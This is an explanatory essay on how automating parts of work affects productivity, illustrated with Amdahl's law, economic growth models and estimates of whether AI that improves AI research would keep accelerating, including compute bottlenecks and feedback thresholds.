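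Passing a test is also different from replacing a worker. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, argued that people learn what a job requires only as machines solve parts of it, so the goal moves further away as the machines improve. Its main example was self-driving cars. Sixteen years after vehicles did well in a 2007 contest on simulated city streets, driverless cars had covered millions of miles but still ran into new problems, such as when one drove into wet concrete. The essay also said that the tests AI was then passing required no background knowledge of a particular workplace and no long, creative thought. The point about long thought is now out of date, because Tier 4 problems and 32-step attacks require long chains of work. The point about workplace knowledge is harder to dismiss, since both still come as complete, well-defined tasks.

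The network tests also leave out some obstacles an attacker would face. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones but no defenders responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

AI can pass a second threshold, cost, after it is already able to do a task. After Mythos Preview first beat The Last Ones, the blog post *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* estimated that a successful attack by the model cost $2,900 to $3,500, including failed runs. An expert who took 14 hours would have cost about $1,750 to $2,600. Eight months later, AISI reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder network.

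## Why can automating most of the work change little, and automating the rest change much?

Most work involves several kinds of task. If a machine speeds up one kind, the others still take as long as before, and they soon take up nearly all the time. Making the machine even faster then barely speeds up the work as a whole, but a small advance on the slow tasks can speed it up a great deal.

### The bottleneck formula

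Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a machine does 90 hours' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 19 hours. It goes 5.3 times as fast instead of ten. More generally, if a share f of the work goes s times as fast, the new time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old time, so

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

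| Share of the work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

If the machine does half the work, making that half ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinite speed-up of that half would only double the project's speed. Each additional hour of work the machine takes over speeds up the project more than the one before. In the last column, removing the first 90 hours of a 100-hour project makes it ten times as fast, and removing the next nine makes it ten times as fast again.

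This late gain is large only if the machines are very fast. If they are ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1 per cent of the work raises the overall speed-up only slightly, from 9.2 times to 10 times.

### When effort can move and tasks can replace one another

The formula assumes that people who finish one task early go straight on to the next, as a programmer working alone does. But if a team has five people who write code and five who check it, an infinitely fast coding machine doesn't increase output at first, because the five checkers can check no more than before. Output doubles once the five coders have learned to check.

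The formula also assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a pair of shoes needs one left and one right. But people can often replace some of one task with more of another that has become cheaper. A programmer might run a hundred automated tests instead of thinking for a day about one design. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can make such replacements. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two tasks when their relative cost changes by 1 per cent.

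At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. At σ = 1 people do just enough extra of the cheaper task for it to keep taking the same share of their time. Above 1 they spend a growing share of their time on it, and with enough of it they could manage without the other task. If people divide their time as well as possible, then

speed-up of the whole = ((1 − f) + f · s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

which is the bottleneck formula when σ = 0 and approaches s^f as σ approaches 1.

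| Elasticity | Half the work, 10 times as fast | Half, infinitely fast | 90%, 10 times as fast | 90%, infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 7.9 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | no limit | 9.1 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 limits the gain, but the limit can be very high. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research this way with an elasticity of 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour on half the research tasks could raise research output about sixfold, and on nine-tenths of them about 370-fold. So we need to know how far people can work around a bottleneck, as well as whether one exists.

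The elasticity also affects estimates of what AI has already achieved. In one estimate that METR (2026) examines, people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11 per cent of wages, and Claude cuts the time those tasks take by 80 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, this raises output by about 17 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. METR thinks 17 per cent is probably too high, because people who get a new tool also change which tasks they do.

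The estimated gain from AI also depends on when a task's share of people's time is measured. Suppose AI makes some work five times as fast, and that work takes 10 per cent of people's time. If this was its share before AI arrived, the gain is about 9 per cent, assuming tasks are done in fixed proportions. If it is the share afterwards, the gain is 40 per cent, as Cunningham (2025) calculates, because the same work would take five times as long without AI.

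### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole countries. Michael Kremer built a model in which a single poor component can ruin an expensive product. It is named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine the idea of weak links with an observation by the economist William Baumol. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products get cheap, and the industry often shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. Spending shifts to industries that improve slowly, so further growth depends increasingly on them. Computing speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, but power stations have become only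 modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation, also uses computing as his main example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. In his slides, Jones raises the possibility that America's steady growth of about 2 per cent a year per person would have slowed without electric power, engines and the Internet, and that AI will only sustain that growth for a while longer.

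Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some part of the economy and nothing else changed. For a part that accounts for a share x of GDP,

GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of one half, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, makes up a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, automating all of it would raise GDP by about 19 per cent.

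That figure is so low partly because the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do nothing else afterwards. If all the resources freed in that third of the economy could be just as useful in the other two-thirds, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ) and the gain about 78 per cent. The actual gain would probably be between the two for some years, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight. The elasticity matters even more, since at 0.75 GDP would more than triple without anyone changing jobs.

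Automating part of a job can also make the rest of it more valuable. Jones argues that this is true of radiologists, who do more than read scans. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they are paid more, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them.

### A late surge or a slow rise?

If machines do their share of the work infinitely fast and the proportions are fixed, the overall speedup is 1 divided by the share that people still do. Its growth then depends on how the last tasks are automated. The next table compares three possibilities.

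| How automation proceeds | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the original work each year | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | no limit |
| A fifth of the remaining work each year | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| The same, but a tenth of the original work always needs people | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The first row is an exact hyperbola, even though automation proceeds at a steady pace. The second is an exponential, and the third is an S-curve with a ceiling of 10. At year 6, the hyperbola is still the lowest of the three.

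Aghion and colleagues study the second pattern for a whole economy. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate. In their example, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, but workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because their tasks are essential and expensive.

Growth can become explosive in their models if machines take over every task, including research, or, with an elasticity of 1, if they take over enough of the tasks. But even full automation might not make growth explosive. Good ideas may get harder to find, which they compare to fishing, where better fishermen don't change "what is in the pond". Some physical input may also be impossible to improve much.

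To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American business as a whole in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Much of the benefit of better machines over that period came from using them for more tasks. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

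Their model of the future has a feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it in two versions:

- **Machines improve as they have across American business.** Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate.
- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

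Jones summarises the result as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the models, growth stays modest for a long time because people keep doing essential tasks and improve at them slowly. It surges only if machines eventually take over those tasks too. In the first version, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in very slow growth look the same for 75 years, so decades of modest growth would be little evidence for either.

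These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 per cent, but their March version puts it at 13. Their measure of past automation also depends on ChatGPT's judgement. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business, but that minimum drops to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

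A more basic problem is that their estimates come from a period when each task usually needed its own machine. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this has changed with general-purpose AI, because what a system learns on one task now helps it with others. It forecasts that robots will be able to do most physical work by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Energy might still limit growth after that, but human labour mostly wouldn't. In the terms of the previous section, the thresholds for the remaining tasks would lie close together, so machines could cross them within a few years.

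That would produce a late surge, but the case for it depends on rapid progress in computer tasks carrying over to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that some such tasks may resist automation without holding back growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The two sides can agree on the formula but differ by decades on when the last tasks will be automated.

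Weak links don't delay harm in the same way, because an attacker needs to break only one link, while building something requires every link to hold. Jones notes that someone could use an AI system that was superhuman only at software to attack the financial system long before such systems had much effect on growth.

### What eight times as much code implies

We can now test this reasoning on research, using figures from AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, or added to its shared codebase, as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026.

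Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, asks how much faster a researcher becomes by producing eight times as much code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI doesn't help with the other half, and a line of code is worth as much as before. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, researchers become √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. Kwa also tries other elasticities and calculates how much faster coding itself must have become in each case to produce that much code.

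| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code would then have required an enormous speed-up, which would also have freed a great deal of time. If code can easily replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The effects cancel this closely only because the increase happens to be close to 7.4 times.

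Under fixed proportions, eight times as much useful code would require eight times as much other research work, but the time saved on coding allows only twice as much. Kwa therefore concludes that coding and other research work can't be strict complements. That conclusion assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. Someone more confident that deciding what to try is a bottleneck could conclude from the same number of lines that much of the new code adds little.

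Kwa takes several such problems seriously:

- **AI may help mainly with unimportant code.** If it speeds up high-stakes code much less than the rest, Kwa gets a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7.
- **AI may use more lines to do the same job.** In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A factor of 1.8 would shrink the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the researcher's speed-up to about 2.
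- **People may write code that they hardly need.** At METR they have made a diagram of all the tasks in a project, for instance, or redone a whole statistical analysis for one check. Some may also write more because coding with AI is fun.

On the other hand, AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output more than tripled in the next six months. Kwa doesn't think newer models are wordy enough to explain that increase. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

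If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. One rule of thumb that Kwa cites puts the overall speedup at about 1.8 times. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. So eight times as much code could plausibly come with less than twice as much progress.

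*Writing vs shipping code* gives more direct evidence that gains shrink along the way. It follows the effect of AI tools through the stages of software production. The tools make people much more productive at writing code, but the effect is much smaller after colleagues review the code, and smaller still in the number of apps launched. The study attributes the difference to the human work at the later stages.

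### Delay or no effect?

A new technology can also have little effect because people haven't yet learned to use it. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who in a 1990 study called factory electrification "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". American factories didn't finish electrifying until the 1940s, about sixty years after the first power stations opened.

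Early factories ran their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done. This often required a new building, and few owners were willing to tear down a good factory to build one.

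Reorganisation can even make a technology look harmful at first. Suppose a firm takes ten of its 100 staff off their usual work to redesign its procedures around AI. Its output falls by about a tenth, and its accounts don't count the new procedures as output. Two years later the same 100 people produce 20 per cent more than they did originally. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity understates progress while firms make these unrecorded investments, and can overstate it once the investments raise output.

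Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* treats early findings as weak evidence because the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data, and because AI keeps changing while researchers study it.

Figures on adoption and profit are also easy to misread. A survey may count a firm as using AI whether it has rebuilt a department around AI or has one employee who asks a chatbot for help with letters. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from work that firms have handed over to it. The second may lag behind the first because of regulation or slow adoption. Profits can also stay flat while AI works well, because firms that all cut their costs may have to cut their prices too, which passes the gain to customers.

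But delay is also a convenient excuse, because it can explain any disappointing result. Electrification is a favourite example partly because it succeeded in the end, and people rarely tell the story of a technology that everyone waited for and that never paid off. To test the explanation, we can look for patterns that delay would produce and a useless technology wouldn't:

- Firms that adopted AI early should gain before similar firms that adopted it late.
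- Gains should grow with the time since a firm reorganised, even if it keeps using the same AI model.
- Firms should be spending money and staff time on reorganisation. If they have finished and still see no gain, delay is no longer a good explanation.

With a bottleneck, by contrast, the gains arrive quickly but then level off, and unfinished work piles up in front of the slow step. In software, that would mean a growing queue of code waiting for review. If a company automates the review and launches more products soon afterwards, review was the bottleneck. If the queue disappears but launches don't increase, either another step is holding them back or the extra code wasn't worth much.

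## When would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

If AI systems could do every step of AI research, including the reviews and decisions that now require people, research would speed up immediately, because a company can run many copies of a system at once. Ord points out that at ten times the human pace, each year would bring a decade of progress. But that is a single jump in speed, and progress would keep accelerating afterwards only if each improvement sped up research by more than enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.

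Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power, don't grow.

### AI workers in the research equation

Jones's research equation, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), needs one change to describe this situation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing, and let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then research effort is

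L = C · A

because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with

p = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed team of human researchers, p = 1 − β. Handing the work to AI adds λ, making the exponent 1 − β + λ. This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r, the returns to research (λ/β), is above 1. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double efficiency.

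If r is above 1, progress will speed up, but how quickly depends on the difference between β and λ. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For the next table, we assume that λ is ½ and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 68% longer | 132 years |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 9% longer | 7.6 years |
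| 1 | 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 6% shorter | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 1.25 | 16% shorter | 2.6 years |
| 3.6 | 1.36 | 22% shorter | 2.1 years |

Processes just above and just below the threshold look alike for a long time. After three doublings, a process with an r of 0.8 is less than three months behind one with an r of 1.2. The amount of acceleration also depends on λ. At λ = 1, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling 11 per cent shorter than the last, instead of 6 per cent.

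Ord stresses that A in this model is efficiency, so the number of AI workers explodes rather than the intelligence of each one. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers would presumably work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient.

The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for the period when people still do part of it. They trace every route by which better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement, multiply the elasticities along each route, and add the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

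Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms lets the same researchers add 0.6 per cent more to A each year. It also raises AI's abilities by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in ability speeds up research by 0.3 per cent, which adds another 0.24 per cent. The total is 0.84, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.3 rises to 0.6, the total is 1.08 and growth accelerates, even though people still do some of the work. The total could later fall below 1 again if a bottleneck weakened one of the links.

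### Software, chip design and chip production

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. Its estimates, some of which come from its companion note on acceleration, look like this:

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | r | Chance that the loop accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
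|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | all research at AI companies | about 3 months to train a leading model | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | a trillion times |
| Chip design | research at chip companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 4 | 65% | a million times |
| Chip production | mining, and building and running chip factories | years to build a factory | above 1 | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy available on Earth |

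The percentages are Forethought's confidence that r exceeds 1, not estimates of how far above 1 it is. They don't account for anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation. Forethought describes the note on acceleration as rough.

Estimates of r for software start from a few fields where researchers have compared effort with gains in efficiency. They are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Better software also lets AI do things it couldn't do before, which raises the estimate, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. Allowing for that shortage, Forethought cites a reasonable range of 0.5 to 2. According to the table above, that could mean anything from a quick acceleration to a steady slowdown.

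Forethought estimates r for chip design by adjusting the historical value of about 5. It takes 60 per cent of that, which gives 3, because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips allow both more AI researchers and more capable ones, and lowers that to 4 because the easier improvements are running out. Each step is a guess, but the guesses would have to be wrong by a lot to bring r below 1.

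Chip production is different because it doesn't need new ideas to grow. If robots can do all the work of making robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles the output of both, so r is about 1 before anyone improves the designs. Scarce raw materials could lower r. AI would probably take over this loop last, because that requires robots that can mine, build and repair.

Loops can strengthen each other. Suppose r is 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chip design, so that either would slow down by itself. When cumulative research effort in both fields doubles, software doubles 0.6 times and chips double 0.7 times. Both kinds of doubling enlarge the AI workforce, so it doubles 1.3 times. Forethought therefore adds the values of r together. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip design combined and 90 per cent for all three loops. These chances aren't independent,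 because all the loops would be weak if more intelligence turned out not to help research much.

Chip production still delays feedback that combines software and hardware. If software has an r of 0.8, software research slows down until factories produce better chips, however strong the combination would eventually be. A combined acceleration could therefore be more likely than one from software alone but take much longer to begin.

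*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with many kinds of research. In their model, research and automation in one industry make research in other industries more productive, and higher output funds further research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop would be strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

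Besides the 5 per cent, which is a small requirement, software research would have to be fully automated, which is a large one. The formula must break down by the date of the singularity, so the six-year figure is better evidence of how strong the feedback is in the simulation than of what would happen in the sixth year.

### What it would take to reach infinity

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any p above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is partly a result of choosing that equation. Take any rule dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress depends only on the present level. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

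∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The model has a singularity if this total is finite. Otherwise, A can grow without limit but is still finite on every date. The difference is easier to see in doublings. In each row below, the first doubling takes one year. The figures in the two middle rows are approximate.

| dA/dt | Time for the nth doubling, in years | Ten doublings | A thousand doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
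|---|---|---|---|---|
| kA | 1 | 10 years | 1,000 years | never |
| kA · log A | 1/n | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | never |
| kA · (log A)² | 1/n² | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| kA² | 1/2^(n−1) | 2.0 years | 2 years | 2 years |

In the second row, the growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, so growth is superexponential. There is no singularity, because the doubling times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite total, although they add up extremely slowly. Ord suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The case is narrow, and duplicated effort could easily prevent it. Growth would still seem fast to people living through it, since a thousandfold gain takes under three years instead of ten.

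The stronger argument against a singularity is that each trip around the feedback loop takes time, called the generation time. Developers have to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. The equations above leave out this delay, so in them every tiny gain feeds back instantly.

Suppose that in each generation the level rises by its own square, starting from 1. If growth is continuous, so that dA/dt = A², the level reaches infinity after one generation time. If it happens in steps, the level goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and about 11 trillion, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero. But if the generation time is fixed, only a limited number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the level stays finite under any rule for the size of the gains.

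A singularity therefore requires the generations to shorten quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite total. Solomonoff's doublings of computer speed meet this condition, since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up needn't be exponential. The total is finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Once the total is finite, even a fixed gain in every generation is enough to reach infinity.

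Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times a great deal and still reach a minimum for each.

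In a scenario Ord considers plausible, AI progress is exponential at first, with human researchers setting the pace. As AI takes over their work, each generation of AI takes less time to develop, so the growth rate rises and progress becomes superexponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster, because machines now set the pace. Finally, the remaining improvements run out and progress levels off.

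Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, until they reach a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, there would be a singularity after exactly five years. With it, A has doubled 16 times by then, growing about 65,000-fold, and keeps doubling every month. So a minimum generation time stops A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows enormous growth.

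AI progress could level off for good well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several limits it could reach first, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Greater efficiency may also do little for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked.

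### A threshold that may not show on a chart

An infection spreads if each patient passes it on to more than one other person. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R = χ · a / σ

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The share of that benefit that survives testing, integration and the training of the next system is χ, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress.

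Suppose a small gain could make later research 10 per cent more productive but also makes the next improvement 5 per cent harder to find. If 60 per cent of the benefit survives, R is 1.2. If 40 per cent survives, R is 0.8. A company could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at testing and adopting its AI systems' ideas, without making the systems any cleverer. In the research equation with AI labour and no losses, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r.

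This model comes closest of those here to a true phase change. The effect of a small extra improvement fades over successive generations when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. This threshold is the same however the chart is drawn, whereas the position of an exponential's knee depends on the chart.

However, R may pass 1 without any obvious change, because the amplification is very weak when R is only just above 1, and the growth curve bends gradually. Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1 either. More money and staff make improvements arrive sooner, but they also use up the easy improvements sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects leave R unchanged. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed of growth. With an R of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a fifth per cycle, or 44 per cent a year, however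 much research the company does.

Burtsev ran the model with different feedback strengths and measured how long AI took to reach broad human competence (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and how much longer it took to get far beyond that (artificial superintelligence, or ASI).

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
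| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little in themselves, because Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts, placed AGI and ASI at arbitrary points on the scale, and chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour. The more useful result is that feedback shortens the later stretch much more than the earlier one, because its effects have had longer to compound. At a = 0.5, R never rises above 1, yet ASI still comes 22 years sooner than with no feedback. At a = 3, R stays slightly above 1 for a while, then drops back before AGI arrives, but the early gain lasts.

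R eventually falls below 1 in every case, because the model has a fixed stock of improvements to find. A new scientific approach could add to that stock and start another period of amplification.

Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three research groups that share their advances freely get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three more secretive groups, even though the open groups put in 20 per cent less effort. These figures are as illustrative as the others, but because laboratories can build on each other's improvements, measurements at a single company could miss an acceleration across the field.

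### More AI workers, or more kinds of work?

Tadepalli points out that a model that counts only the amount of AI labour implies that some number of first-year computer science students would be equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing on the research tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

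With a fixed number of human researchers and computers, acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks without running any additional AI workers. Research output then stops rising because it can't exceed what all the people and AI systems could supply together.

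Each condition has its own version of r, which again has to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These are continuously compounded yearly rates, and mean that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while staff grew about 2.4-fold.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to measure capability. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, Tadepalli calculates capability returns of 3.45.

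Both numbers are above 1 but very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws, which suggests the supply of AI labour is more likely to be the obstacle than the range of tasks AI can do.

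This conclusion depends heavily on time horizons. Choosing which experiment to run might take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a programming task that takes a person a day. If much of the remaining human work is like that, time horizons overstate how fast AI is taking it over, and capability could be the obstacle after all.

On the other hand, progress in the model can accelerate even though AI never takes over all of the human work, as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks quickly enough. The model also represents AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

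Efficiency and research ability could also improve quickly without making AI much more useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI algorithms, from the broad capabilities on which most of the economy depends. A feedback loop that relies only on narrow capabilities might accelerate for some time before it had much effect outside AI laboratories.

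### Experiments need computing power

In the models so far, research depends only on workers' thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI models, and in an acceleration driven by software alone, the amount of computing power is fixed. If a million AI researchers are already waiting to use the same computers, adding another million may not speed up research at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add computing power for experiments to the research equation. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour.

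| Elasticity of substitution | Explosive growth with fixed computing power requires |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r above 1, as before |
| exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's weight in research |
| below 1 | ideas that get easier to find as technology advances (β below 0) |

In the middle row, an explosion requires r to be above 2 if labour and computing power have equal weight. The condition in the last row almost rules out an explosion, because it requires ideas to get easier to find. If they did, progress would have accelerated with human researchers alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

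To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing as prices changed from 2014 to 2024. The data gave two opposite answers:

- Measuring research computing in raw calculations gives an elasticity of 2.58. Labour can easily replace computing power, so the bottleneck shouldn't prevent an explosion.
- Measuring it in experiments close to the size of the company's largest models gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

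The answers differ because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest models need a thousand times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. During the study period, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were choosing it in place of staff, but if the experiments they needed were getting more expensive, they were spending more because they couldn't do without them.

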